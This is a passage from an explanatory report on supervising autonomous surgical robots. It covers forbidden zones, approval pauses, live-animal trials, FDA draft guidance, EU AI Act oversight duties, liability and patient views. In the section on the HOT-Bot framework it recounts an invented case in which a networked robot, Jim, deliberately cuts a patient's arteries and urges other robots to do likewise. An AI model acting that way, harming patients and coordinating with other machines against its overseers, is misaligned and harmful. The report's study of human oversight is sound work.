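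The most obvious remedy is to slow the robot down. To leave the supervisor time to intervene, it can move no faster than the distance to the danger divided by the time she needs, which here is 5 millimetres ÷ 1.5 seconds, or about 3.3 millimetres per second. Moving that slowly all the time would make operations much longer, which adds risks for a patient under anaesthesia. It would be better to slow down only near structures that the surgeon must not damage.

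That requires the robot to locate those structures correctly. So does setting up forbidden zones, which are regions the controller blocks an instrument from entering whatever the model commands. A zone works instantly and doesn't depend on a person's attention, so it is a better defence than a stop button against an instrument that slips or overshoots. But if the software has mistaken the common bile duct for the cystic duct, it will draw the zone around the wrong duct and send the scissors to the common bile duct. To protect against that error, the zone has to be based on something other than the robot's reading of the image, such as the surgeon's marking of the duct or an X-ray with dye.

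Pauses before irreversible steps help with both problems. Cutting the duct is irreversible, unlike moving a gripper to it. If the robot stops with its scissors open around the tissue and waits for approval, the supervisor can look for as long as she needs and no longer has to react before it cuts. Saeidi and colleagues used such pauses in live pigs, having the operator approve each firing of STAR's needle.

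Pauses only help if the supervising surgeon uses them to check the robot's next step. In the experiment with still frames, surgeons accepted about 60% of the wrong cutting suggestions, even though they had time to look. If a robot asked permission for all 17 tasks, its supervisor would get used to pressing "yes", so it should ask only before the few steps that matter. The surgeon should also have something besides the robot's own description to check those steps against.

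To take over after stopping the robot, the supervisor also has to work out which clips are on, what the instruments are holding and whether something is already bleeding, and then finish by hand. A robot can make this easier by displaying a list of completed steps and by letting her practise interrupting it before she needs to.

### Live rabbits

Yee and colleagues have since tested a robot controlled by a learned model on live animals. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four rabbits. They trained the model on the recordings and ran it on four other rabbits, using two robot arms and an electrical cutting instrument.

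The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. It took 15 to 34 seconds per animal, and the surgeon did not touch the instruments during that time. In the fourth rabbit, a safety check on the arm's joints stopped the robot at the handover, before it could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the following week without visible problems.

The surgeon still placed the instruments, could take back control at any moment, and pressed a key to tell the robot which of four phases came next: approach the appendix, lift it, approach the cutting site or cut. The researchers had built software to recognise the phase from the video, but in the live animals it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about as often as a random choice among the four phases would.

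In live rabbits, the machine could handle the instruments but could not determine what to do next. Determining the next step is roughly what SRT-H's upper model did on dead organs. In simulation, replacing the correct phase with the software's guess cut the share of successful attempts from 81% to 25%. The researchers don't claim full autonomy for their system.

They also added the kind of safeguards needed in the half-second example. The cutting current could flow only if the model's signal was strong enough and came twice in a row, the instrument's jaws were closed, someone had armed the system, and the operator's safety switch allowed it. Four of these five conditions could be met just as easily with the wrong tissue between the jaws, and only the safety switch depended on someone who could recognize the mistake.

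Developers commonly check a model by measuring how closely its predicted movements match the surgeon's in recordings it hasn't seen. The researchers also found that as they let more of the model adapt to their data, this match improved, but the robot became more dangerous in simulation. The share of attempts in which it strained badly against the opening in the abdominal wall, or drove an instrument into a surface, rose from 6% to 69%. This should worry anyone who has to approve such a robot, because a regulator who saw only how well the movements matched would have preferred the most dangerous version.

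The test was small, with only four rabbits on a single day, and a healthy rabbit's appendix differs from an inflamed human one. Still, the rabbits were breathing and could bleed, unlike the gallbladders in the SRT-H test.

### Bleeding and bone

Other teams are working on the missing capabilities separately. *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (2026) describes a robot that sucks away blood with one arm and seals the wound with the other. The researchers tested it on a spleen outside the body, with liquid pumped through it to imitate bleeding. They note that a common method for tracking blood in video assumes that only fluid and instruments move, so a patient's breathing would disrupt it.

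Commercial knee robots mostly follow bone cuts that the surgeon planned beforehand, as ROBODOC did in the hip. *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model to generate the robot's movements during the operation, using the scan, live video and the tracked positions of the bones. The model was trained on data from 21 knee replacements and succeeded 86% of the time in seven trials on an artificial knee. A built-in rule prevents it from issuing a cutting command before the saw is properly aligned.

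Success here meant that the cuts matched the planned surfaces closely enough. That is a sensible first test, but a 14% failure rate on a plastic or metal joint is far too high for use in patients, where existing robots already cut accurately. The new approach would have to show that adapting during surgery improves something patients notice.

Most research on autonomous assistants is less ambitious than STAR or SRT-H. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that help a surgeon, and in about 70% of them the robot only steered the camera. The teams tested their systems on artificial models, in simulation or on organs outside the body. Camera control is a good place to start because a surgeon notices immediately when the view is wrong, and the mistake rarely injures anyone.

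Neither STAR nor SRT-H seems to have operated on a patient yet. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a 2026 review, still calls STAR the most advanced preclinical example of its kind, and predicts that autonomy will take longer in the chest, where the lungs move and the great vessels are close. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* reports that most commercial surgical robots remain at level 0. That review evidently counts teleoperation as no autonomy, whereas the FDA count puts da Vinci at level 1, but under both classifications the surgeon controls the movements.

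### The humanoid operations of July 2026

In July 2026, a human-shaped robot removed the gallbladders of two live pigs at the University of California, San Diego. A senior surgeon controlled it from a console throughout, wearing a headset that showed the camera image (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026, *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*). The robot's software worked out how to move its arms so that the instruments followed the surgeon's hands, but it chose none of the surgical movements. Some headlines nevertheless suggested that the robot had operated by itself.

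The researchers used a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, for practical reasons. Da Vinci needs its own instruments and a lot of floor space, while a humanoid might work in an ordinary operating room, hold ordinary instruments and do other hospital jobs between operations. It might also be cheaper. The G1 is a fairly inexpensive commercial model.

The humanoid was not yet a good surgical robot. The delay between the surgeon's hand and the instrument was about 156 milliseconds, slightly more than the 150 that researchers consider desirable. When the team commanded the robot to trace a circle 80 millimetres across, the tip strayed by about 10 millimetres. In a standard training exercise with pegs, 13 surgeons took an average of 118 seconds with da Vinci, 560 with the humanoid and 878 with similar wristed, hand-held instruments.

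In the pigs, the team set up or repositioned the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second. Breathing and a slight drift of the robot's base shifted the point where the instruments entered the body, and the team paused to recalibrate when the shift became too large. The second pig had minor bile spillage and bleeding from the liver, which the surgeon controlled. The team finished both operations without switching to ordinary keyhole or open surgery.

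The only step not done through the humanoid was clipping the duct and artery. No clip applier fitted it, so the team removed one of its arms from the field and used hand-held instruments. SRT-H had specialised in clipping, but it had not done the dissection that a surgeon did through the humanoid. No robot has removed a gallbladder alone, although readers who combine the two stories might think that one now can.

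### Where nobody can take over

The US government is now funding work on more independent machines. In August 2026, ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research, backed work on autonomous systems for treating stroke and on microrobots, tiny devices that work inside the body.

Stroke treatment is one of the better arguments for autonomy. When a clot blocks an artery in the brain, the patient loses brain tissue every minute, and many hospitals have no specialist who can remove the clot. A robot that could remove it unaided might save people who would otherwise spend the critical hours in an ambulance.

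But such a hospital would have no one to take over. A supervisor who has never removed a clot could press the stop button, but the patient would still have a blocked artery, now with an instrument in it. A specialist watching from another city could judge the images better but couldn't finish by hand if the robot or the connection failed. Developers can justify that risk if the robot does better than the realistic alternative, which for these patients may be a long transfer or no treatment. They would have to show this in trials that count the failures nobody could rescue, and they shouldn't call the person with the stop button a safeguard unless she can do something useful after pressing it.

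## What US and European law requires of the human in charge

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a surgical robot in the US, but it doesn't regulate how surgeons practise. Device law therefore affects the supervising surgeon mostly through what the maker must test, teach and put in the instructions. Courts decide afterwards whether the surgeon was careful enough. The European Union's AI Act goes further by listing what a person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to do, although those duties don't yet apply to medical devices.

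### The FDA's draft guidance on surgical robots

In September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on what companies should submit when they apply to sell a robotically assisted surgical device. According to Medmarc, it appears to be the agency's first formal guidance on these devices. It came 33 years after the agency cleared AESOP. FDA guidance doesn't bind companies, and the draft can still change.

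*FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) lists the topics in the 50-page draft, including delays between console and instrument, control of the instruments' position, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training. Labelling and training affect the surgeon most directly. Most surgeons learn to use the robot from the manufacturer's own course, so what the FDA expects of that course could determine much of what a new user knows about the machine's faults.

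The FDA's draft covers teleoperated systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots and remote teleoperation, in which the console is outside the operating room, though the FDA notes that some of its recommendations may still be relevant to both.

The word "supervision" makes the boundary unclear. A robot that mills bone works under a surgeon's supervision, but it cuts by itself rather than by teleoperation, so it probably falls outside the draft. If so, the FDA has written its first guidance for robots whose movements the surgeon controls, not those whose mistakes a supervisor would find hardest to stop. Starting with surgeon-controlled robots is defensible because the great majority of robots on the market are at level 1, and detailed rules for autonomous surgery might fit the technology badly by the time it arrives.

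### Testing whether users catch errors

Human factors testing examines how people use a device and what mistakes they make with it. In May, the FDA (2026) issued final guidance on what companies should submit about this testing for medical devices in general.

A company has to identify critical tasks, which are those where a user's mistake could cause serious harm. Under an earlier draft of the FDA's guidance, a new device with a critical task went straight into the category with the heaviest requirements. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026), the final version also has the company consider how long people have used the interface for the same purpose, how complex it is and whether existing safeguards are adequate before deciding whether it should submit test results.

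Noticing a wrong overlay should count as a critical task, since a surgeon who misses the error may cut a bile duct. The test is meant to find out whether the surgeon's own knowledge of anatomy is an adequate safeguard, so it would be circular for a company to cite that knowledge as a reason not to provide results.

The test could be small. At the acceptance rate found in the still-frame experiment (60.6%), about nine of 15 surgeons shown one wrong overlay each would accept it. A company that tested its product only with correct overlays would not learn how often surgeons accept wrong ones.

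Most comments on the robot draft have been about other things. Industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance and answer questions about animal tests and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The Advanced Medical Technology Association, which represents device makers, asked in November for a more risk-based, less prescriptive text, Targeted News Service reports. Flexibility suits a field whose machines differ so much, but it would also give companies more say over whether to test how well surgeons check the robot.

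The final version is among the FDA's top priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

### The December workshop

The FDA scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on the robots that the draft does not cover. It invited manufacturers, clinicians and patients to describe their experience with autonomous and remotely operated devices, to help it evaluate the devices' benefits and risks (*Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities*, 2026). Medmarc lists the planned topics as terminology, technical considerations, probable benefits and risks, and future policy, including for devices not yet on sale.

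Terminology matters too, because experts have classified the same bone-milling robot as both level 3 and level 4. If the FDA tied its requirements to such levels, manufacturers would have a strong incentive to argue for the lower one.

A paper for an earlier FDA workshop, which FDAnews (2015) published, already mentioned that surgical robots might eventually become fully autonomous.

### Weighing risk by autonomy and harm

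On 18 August, the FDA (2026) released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text or other new output. It would rate each function of a device on two scales, one for how independently the device acts and one for how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

The first scale has four positions. The examples in the table's middle column come from a summary by Mondaq (2026), and the surgical examples are added for comparison. Many surgical overlays don't use generative AI, so the paper wouldn't cover them.

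| Position | Medical example | Surgical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | A score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event | An outline around a duct |
| Informational, action-directing | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care | A line showing where to cut |
| Action-taking, supervised | Starting a set of clinical orders under a clinician's supervision | A robot that clips the duct while a surgeon watches |
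| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a clinician | A robot that clips the duct with nobody watching |

The second scale lets the FDA account for how dangerous each independent action is. Prescribing an antibiotic for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than starting a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, even with similar supervision.

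The weak point is the line between supervised and autonomous action. A surgeon who approves each cut after looking at the tissue and one who has half a second to press a stop button would both count as supervisors, but only the first can prevent most mistakes.

Another idea in the paper addresses this better. The FDA is considering treating errors in measurements and some other technical outputs as more serious, even when the device recommends nothing, because users often can't check the basis of these outputs. By that reasoning, a screen that shows an instrument's position behind bone deserves more scrutiny than a coloured area over a duct the surgeon can see.

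The FDA also suggests evaluating these devices somewhat as doctors are evaluated. A device would first pass benchmark tests, the equivalent of board exams, and then show that it works in clinical conditions. The second stage could range from a review of old patient data to a randomised trial. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA considers it impractical to test every input such a device might receive.

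One option is shadow deployment, which usually means running the device alongside normal care without letting it influence anyone. This is a safe way to count the machine's errors, but it can't reveal automation bias, because no clinician acts on the output. A device could therefore do well in this test and still make its users worse at noticing problems.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. This might include repeating the benchmark tests and having clinicians review samples of real cases. That would be better than waiting for reports of malfunctions, but the patients treated in the meantime would bear the extra risk.

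None of this is policy yet. The paper sets no current expectations for manufacturers (National Law Review, 2026), and the FDA took comments on it until 19 October.

### When a surgical robot counts as high-risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves most of its duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 6, AI in a medical device belongs in that class if it meets two conditions:

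- the AI is itself the device, or it is a safety component, such as a part whose failure would endanger someone;
- medical device law requires an independent body to assess the device before it goes on sale.

European law requires this outside assessment for all but the lowest-risk devices. A robot whose AI steers a blade would meet both conditions, as would most software that tells a surgeon where to cut. The Act therefore covers guidance software that falls outside the scale of robot autonomy.

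The EU AI Act might not cover a modern ROBODOC. The Act's definition of AI is meant to exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, and a robot that mills a planned cavity may be such a system. If so, it would still need approval under medical device law, but the Act's human oversight duties would not apply, even though the robot cuts bone by itself.

### Article 14 and automation bias

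Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. As appropriate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
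- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

It is good that the law names automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that awareness does little to prevent it. A surgeon can know about the bias and still accept a wrong overlay because she believes she has checked this one.

The requirement for a safe state is harder to meet in surgery, because a surgical robot can't always stop as harmlessly as SEDASYS could. A safe stop may have to include a surgeon who can reach the patient and finish the operation.

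Article 14 mainly covers the design of the system. Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

A hospital that took these duties seriously would ask the maker of a gallbladder overlay how often surgeons had caught the software's errors in tests. It would train its surgeons on wrong overlays as well as correct ones, and let them switch the overlay off without giving a reason. It would check the logs for cases where surgeons had followed bad advice, and make sure that everyone using the overlay could do the operation without it.

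Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer has to catch. A hospital could show that its surgeons had attended a course, signed a form about automation bias and had access to an off switch, even if they still accepted most wrong suggestions. Technical standards could set a minimum by requiring a test with deliberate errors and a pass mark.

### Postponed until August 2028

These duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 August 2028. A product already on the market by then stays exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design. A hospital that buys an overlay in early 2028 could therefore use it for years without the protections of Article 14.

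Until then, patients have some protection from European medical device law, which already requires makers to reduce the risk of mistakes by users. A surgeon's acceptance of a misleading overlay would count as such a mistake, although the law doesn't name automation bias.

The duties may also change before they take effect. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could instead add similar requirements to medical device law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to approve the change.

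Manufacturers fairly complain that two overlapping laws add paperwork without necessarily making a device safer. But medical device law mostly regulates manufacturers, while Article 26 applies to hospitals. If the Commission copied only the design requirements, a manufacturer would still have to provide an off switch, but the hospital might no longer have a specific duty to put a competent person with enough authority in charge of the device.

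### How surgeon, hospital and maker share the blame

A surgeon is liable for a patient's injury if she was negligent, meaning that she fell short of the care expected of a competent surgeon. The hospital may be liable for its employees' mistakes, and for its own if it trained them badly or failed to maintain the machine. The maker may be liable for a defective product or inadequate warnings.

*The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) argues that these boundaries blur as robots become more autonomous, because the surgeon, the support staff and the robot share the work. An injury may result from how several parts interact, even if no single person or company clearly failed. The paper suggests standard contract terms called Robo-Terms, modelled on those that divide risks between parties in international trade. Such terms could prevent disputes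 between a hospital and a manufacturer, but they could also let the party with better lawyers pass its risks to the other, and the patient would have no part in the negotiation.

In the US, the learned intermediary doctrine reduces a company's liability to patients if it has adequately informed the doctor about its product's risks, because the doctor is supposed to use that information on the patient's behalf. The doctrine makes more sense for a drug with known side effects than for software that is wrong in one case out of 20, since knowing the error rate doesn't help a surgeon recognise which case is wrong.

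In a complex automated system, the nearest human may take the blame for an accident she had little power to prevent. Madeleine Elish, a researcher who studies technology and society, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Taking the blame protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Intuitive (2026), which makes the da Vinci robot, describes its long-term aim as supervised autonomy that preserves "surgeon accountability and control". Control is much harder to preserve than accountability, which a single contract clause can assign. If a future surgical robot moved too fast for anyone to stop it, the surgeon could still be accountable for the robot's mistakes without being able to prevent them.

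### What the public thinks

The iRobotSurgeon survey asked people whom they would blame for injuries involving robots. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (2022) reports 2,191 completed responses from 78 countries, collected in 2020. Each person read five invented cases and chose whether the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or someone else was most responsible.

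| Case | Most often blamed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon operating remotely cuts a major vessel and can't stop the bleeding with the robot | The operating surgeon | 67.6% |
| A robotic telescope gives wrong information and the surgeon cuts a vessel | Manufacturer | 69.6% |
| A correctly programmed robot puts a screw in the wrong place in the spine | Manufacturer | 63.4% |
| A robot replaces a hip as planned, but the patient has worse pain | Surgeon | 45.6% |
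| A robot using a technique it invented can't manage a complication | Manufacturer | 36.7% |

In the last case, 33.4% blamed the surgeon, who had only referred the patient, and 23.3% blamed the hospital. In the spinal case, the published totals imply that about 24% blamed the surgeon, although an investigation had found that she programmed the robot correctly. The researchers think the results for the autonomous robots support Elish's idea.

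The last case supports the crumple zone argument better than the hip replacement does. In the hip case, the surgeon recommended the operation and the robot carried it out as planned. Someone could reasonably blame the surgeon for recommending the wrong treatment, and that would not make the surgeon a crumple zone.

The format probably also inflated blame, because people had to choose one party. Among the 811 answers of "someone else", the most common comment was that nobody was responsible, and about a fifth said that more than one party was. The respondents weren't a representative sample either, since they came from the researchers' social networks and from an online service that paid them a dollar each.

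The case of the misleading telescope is the closest to a wrong overlay, and most people did not blame the surgeon for the device's failure. But they had read that the device malfunctioned, and the parties in the TruDi lawsuits disagree about whether TruDi malfunctioned. A jury might be less forgiving if it hears only that a surgeon cut the wrong structure while a machine was giving advice.

People who worked in healthcare were slightly more likely to blame the surgeon and slightly less likely to blame the manufacturer. This might matter in court, where the expert witnesses are usually doctors.

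### A wrong overlay and a cut duct

Suppose an overlay on the surgeon's screen mislabels the common bile duct as the cystic duct. The surgeon looks at the screen, agrees and cuts. The manufacturer's instructions told her to confirm the anatomy herself.

In an American court, the case against her would probably center on the critical view of safety. If she never tried to get it, it is fair to blame her, because the check is meant to prevent this mistake whether or not the surgeon uses software. If she honestly thought she had it, she could cite the still-frame experiment to argue that a careful surgeon might have been misled too. The court might not accept this, because a common mistake can still be negligent.

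The maker would point to its instructions and to the learned intermediary doctrine. The patient's best reply would be that the design was defective because it depended on a human check that surgeons often fail. The experiment that helps the surgeon would also support this argument, particularly if the maker had never tested its own product with wrong overlays. But the argument is untested, and a small experiment with mock overlays might not persuade a jury. The hospital's share of liability would depend on whether it had trained the surgeon to use the software and how it had responded to earlier errors.

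If the same thing happened in Europe with a system covered by Article 14, the maker could say that the surgeon had instructions, a warning about automation bias and an off switch. Those measures might comply with the law even though they didn't prevent the injury to the duct. If the system did break the rules, the EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, would help the patient. It treats software as a product and requires courts to presume a defect if a product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, unless the maker proves otherwise. In Germany, if surgery with such an overlay still counted as a new method, the hospital might also have had to warn the patient that it could carry unknown risks, as the highest civil court held for ROBODOC.

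Suppose that scar tissue hid the duct and the overlay came from a registered scan, so nothing the surgeon could see contradicted it. Blaming her for failing to notice the error would make her a crumple zone, taking the blame for the machine's failure. She may still have been wrong to cut, because she could have imaged the ducts with dye or switched to open surgery. Whether cutting without doing either was negligent depends on how reliable she had reason to think the overlay was, and most of her information about its reliability came from its maker.

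As in the TruDi lawsuits, much would depend on what records survive. The AI Act requires hospitals to keep the system's logs for six months, but a patient may take much longer to sue. The logs also might not include the video of the tissue, and without it nobody can tell whether a careful surgeon would have seen the mistake.

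## Proposals for the role the clinician should keep

Most people who write about surgical robots want the surgeon to be more than formally in charge, and many call this meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2013, the campaign group Article 36 argued that a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, does not meaningfully control the weapon.

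### Matching control to the robot

Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, applied the idea to surgery. They think that a surgeon needs enough time and information to form her own judgement, and that how much is enough depends on what the robot does, how it does it and where in the body it works. They put teleoperated robots such as da Vinci at level 0, one level lower than Lee and colleagues do.

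At level 0, the surgeon only has to check that the instrument does what she meant, which she can hardly avoid doing.

At level 1, the robot can also resist the clinician. For instance, a forbidden zone may block a movement she has good reason to make, so she needs a way to override it. She knows why the robot is resisting if she drew the zone herself, but she has to check the zone more often if software learned to draw it from data.

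At level 2 autonomy, the clinician supervises while the robot does a task by itself. Ficuciello and colleagues think supervising is easier with bone than with soft tissue, where she has to look more often and judge whether the robot has adapted correctly each time the tissue moves.

At level 3 autonomy, the clinician has to understand the reasons for each plan the robot proposes and compare the plans in the time available. This could get harder if robots start learning from other robots' plans instead of from surgeons.

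The distinction between soft and rigid anatomy is useful, but ROBODOC is a poor example of the easier, rigid case. Ficuciello and colleagues cite a comparison of 78 hip replacements in which the robot's stems fitted better and no thigh bone cracked during robotic milling. But in the 2003 trial the damage was to a muscle tendon beside the bone. A supervisor who watched less closely because bone is predictable would have overlooked the tissue most at risk.

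They also describe a conflict in microsurgery, where surgeons join tiny vessels and nerves. Few people can do this well, so a robot that did it automatically could help many more patients. But if only an expert can tell when the robot is going wrong, less experienced surgeons can't supervise it. Training might solve part of this, because recognising a bad join is probably easier than making a good one, but the supervisor still couldn't redo the join by hand.

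Ficuciello and colleagues would consider letting a robot act without human approval in some emergencies. Their example is severe bleeding from an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, where a robot might stabilise the patient faster than a surgeon could approve a plan. The permission would cover one narrow task, and no robot had such permission when they wrote. This goes much further than SEDASYS, which could act without approval mainly when giving less of a drug. Removing approval seems reasonable only if the robot has already done better than surgeons at that task.

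### HOT-Bot: a surgeon in the loop, for now

Jones and Bramstedt (2026), in *The Bot is Up!*, take a firmer line. Niall Jones is a children's surgeon, and Katrina Bramstedt heads bioethics at the drug company Roche. Their HOT-Bot framework is named after three requirements for developers:

- Humane: the robot should benefit patients, protect their privacy, treat them fairly and have safety built into its design.
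- Oversight: the surgeon can override or stop the robot at any time, and remains accountable for the operation.
- Transparency: labels and consent forms tell surgeons and patients what the AI does and where its limits are.

Their argument rests on the precautionary principle, which is to act against serious harm before it happens. They conclude that fully autonomous surgery should not go ahead for now, and they illustrate the danger with two invented cases.

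In one scenario, a highly autonomous robot called Jasmine finishes an operation without detecting a treatable cancer next to the surgical site. The surgeon is not watching. Six months later the patient has weight loss, pain and bleeding, and the tumour is much larger. Nobody had told her that an AI-assisted robot would operate.

In the other, a fully autonomous robot called Jim is connected to the internet and to other surgical robots. During a hernia repair, it deliberately cuts the leg's main artery and vein and encourages the other robots to do the same. More than 50,000 patients could be affected.

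Jasmine's case is a good argument for telling patients about the robot. It is a weaker argument for having a surgeon watch, because surgeons miss things too, as the endoscope experiment showed. Whether a surgeon would have helped depends on how often surgeons and robots each miss such tumours, which an invented case can't show.

A less far-fetched version of Jim's case is quite possible. A faulty software update could reach robots in hundreds of hospitals on the same day, whereas one surgeon's mistake harms one patient. A surgeon at each table could limit the damage and warn other hospitals, though she might not be quick enough to prevent the first cut. Testing updates properly and keeping robots off the internet during operations would probably protect more people.

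Jones and Bramstedt also want robots to signal uncertainty. A robot that found an unexpected tumour and had no clear instruction would tell the surgeon instead of guessing or freezing. This is a good idea, but it would not have helped Jasmine's patient, because the robot never detected the tumour.

Jones and Bramstedt would keep the surgeon "for now" and say that any further autonomy must have ethics built in from the start. The biggest gap in their proposal is that they don't specify how well a robot would have to perform before the surgeon could leave. Without such a test, the precaution could last indefinitely, including for patients whose alternative is no treatment.

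### Chief decision-maker and supervisor

Granados, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, expect surgeons to spend less time handling instruments and more time deciding which tasks to delegate and supervising the result. Software would list options for the next step, each with its estimated chance of success and a margin of error. The surgeon would select one, change it if necessary and carry it out.

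One proposal is to keep the decision with the surgeon, for three reasons. Liability would be unclear if humans and AI shared the work. AI trained on past cases will struggle with emergencies, unusual patients and new operations. Surgeons also generally understand the situation in the operating room best.

The point about unusual cases is the strongest. Unclear liability is a problem for lawmakers to fix, and it has no bearing on who would make the better decision. The surgeon's better grasp of the situation may not last, because according to the same article, operating rooms will be full of sensors and software that will "almost certainly" beat surgeons at predicting outcomes during operations.

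If that prediction comes true, choosing from the list will become awkward. Suppose the software gives one option a 94% chance of success and another 81%. The surgeon needs a reason beyond her own preference to pick the second. She might have seen something the sensors missed, or she might know that this patient would accept a higher risk of a repeat operation to avoid a permanent stoma (an opening in the abdomen for waste). The software's definition of success may not include the patient's preference.

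The article is less clear about the rest of the team. Granados and colleagues warn that surgeons who see themselves as sole decision-makers have caused disasters by ignoring colleagues, and they hope AI will give nurses and assistants evidence to support their objections. But they also want the software to show different information to different roles, to keep the chain of authority clear, which could leave a nurse without the warning needed to challenge a surgeon's decision.

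A field study of joint replacements with the Mako robot supports giving more weight to the team. The Australian Cobotics Centre reports that researchers watched 15 operations and found surgeons, nurses and robot specialists negotiating who was responsible for what. It would be safer to show everyone in the room the software's safety warnings and leave the final decision with the surgeon.

Frontiers in Science (2026), which published the article, commissioned commentaries on it. Zorawar Singh and Louis Kavoussi, of the US hospital group Northwell Health, think AI could make surgery more consistent, but want safeguards so that surgeons can still innovate and develop the judgement they need to oversee machines. Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University wants robots and people to share an understanding of the situation. He also wants models of the individual patient to be used to keep the robot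 within protective boundaries. In a third commentary, Michail Koutentakis and colleagues call for coordinated international governance.

Singh and Kavoussi's concern seems the most urgent, because supervision uses up skill that surgeons gained by operating. Hospitals could also weaken the surgeon's role without removing it. JMIR reports a concern that hospitals will standardise the use of autonomous systems to treat more patients, leaving less room for clinical judgement.

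### When a veto makes results worse

All these proposals let the surgeon overrule the machine. That helps when she catches its errors, but it can do harm when the machine is more accurate than she is and she overrules it too often.

Granados and colleagues cite evidence, not specific to surgery, that humans working with AI perform worse on average than the better of the two alone. Results were worst on decision-making tasks. The combination did beat humans working alone, so a hospital that compared surgeons with and without AI could find a real improvement and miss that the AI would have done better by itself.

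The still-frame experiment allows a rough estimate of when a veto helps. Surgeons rejected 39% of the wrong overlays and 23% of the correct ones. After each rejection, the surgeon has to decide for herself where to cut, and she may choose badly. The veto reduces errors only if the wrong overlays she rejects outnumber the mistakes she makes after rejecting. The table applies these rejection rates to 1,000 suggestions from programs of different quality.

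| Program is wrong in | Wrong suggestions rejected | Correct suggestions rejected | Veto helps if the surgeon then errs in fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% of cases | 122 | 160 | 43% of rejected cases |
| 5% of cases | 20 | 220 | 8% of rejected cases |
| 1% of cases | 4 | 229 | 2% of rejected cases |

Almost any competent surgeon should keep her veto over a program as poor as the one in the experiment. If the program were wrong in 1% of cases, her decisions after rejecting its choices would have to be nearly perfect to justify keeping the veto.

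This is too pessimistic in some ways. Surgeons would probably reject fewer suggestions from a program they knew to be good. The program's errors may also cluster in inflamed gallbladders, and the surgeon could learn little about the risk there from an average error rate of 1%. STAR's stitching in live pigs shows how valuable a human check can be when errors are frequent and visible.

More importantly, a surgeon who rejects an overlay can clear away more tissue, inject dye or ask a colleague instead of guessing. If she responds to her doubt with another test instead of a cut, her error rate after rejections could be very low, and the veto would be worth having even with an excellent program.

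There is also a moral argument for the human check. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that someone who sets aside evidence she has seen because the machine is usually right has not justified the decision for the person it affects. They find this more troubling than openly giving the decision to a machine, since the human was there to exercise judgement. But if the machine is right far more often than she is, its record is a good reason to follow it, and the patient would probably want her to. The argument is stronger when she has seen something the machine had no access to, or when she keeps trusting it after repeated errors.

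### What patients want

For *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The video interviews usually lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Twenty-three of the patients had had robotic surgery, 19 had not, and eight didn't know whether they had.

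Just over half of respondents (56%) were quite or extremely willing to have surgery with a semi-autonomous robot. Fewer were willing to let it control the instruments (43%, though the paper's summary gives 46%), and only 14% were willing to let it make decisions that could leave them disabled. Nearly all wanted the surgeon to have a high level of control over every part of the operation, and all expected the surgeon to be in the room.

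Some patients feared that surgeons would come to depend on the robot (automation complacency) and lose the ability to operate without it (deskilling). One woman asked, if something went wrong, "does the surgeon actually know how to finish the surgery?" Before consenting, three-quarters wanted to know how the surgeon would deal with a robot failure.

The sample was small, and fewer than one in ten of the patients contacted took part. The interviewers also began by listing benefits of semi-autonomous surgery and avoided the term "AI", which may have made people more willing to accept it. The 56% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many patients would agree to the surgery in a real clinic. The worries about over-reliance are more informative, because people can see that problem without being experts in robotics.

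Patients' wish for a surgeon in the room also conflicts with one of the benefits they mentioned, better access to surgery in places with few surgeons.

### Ways to make the check real

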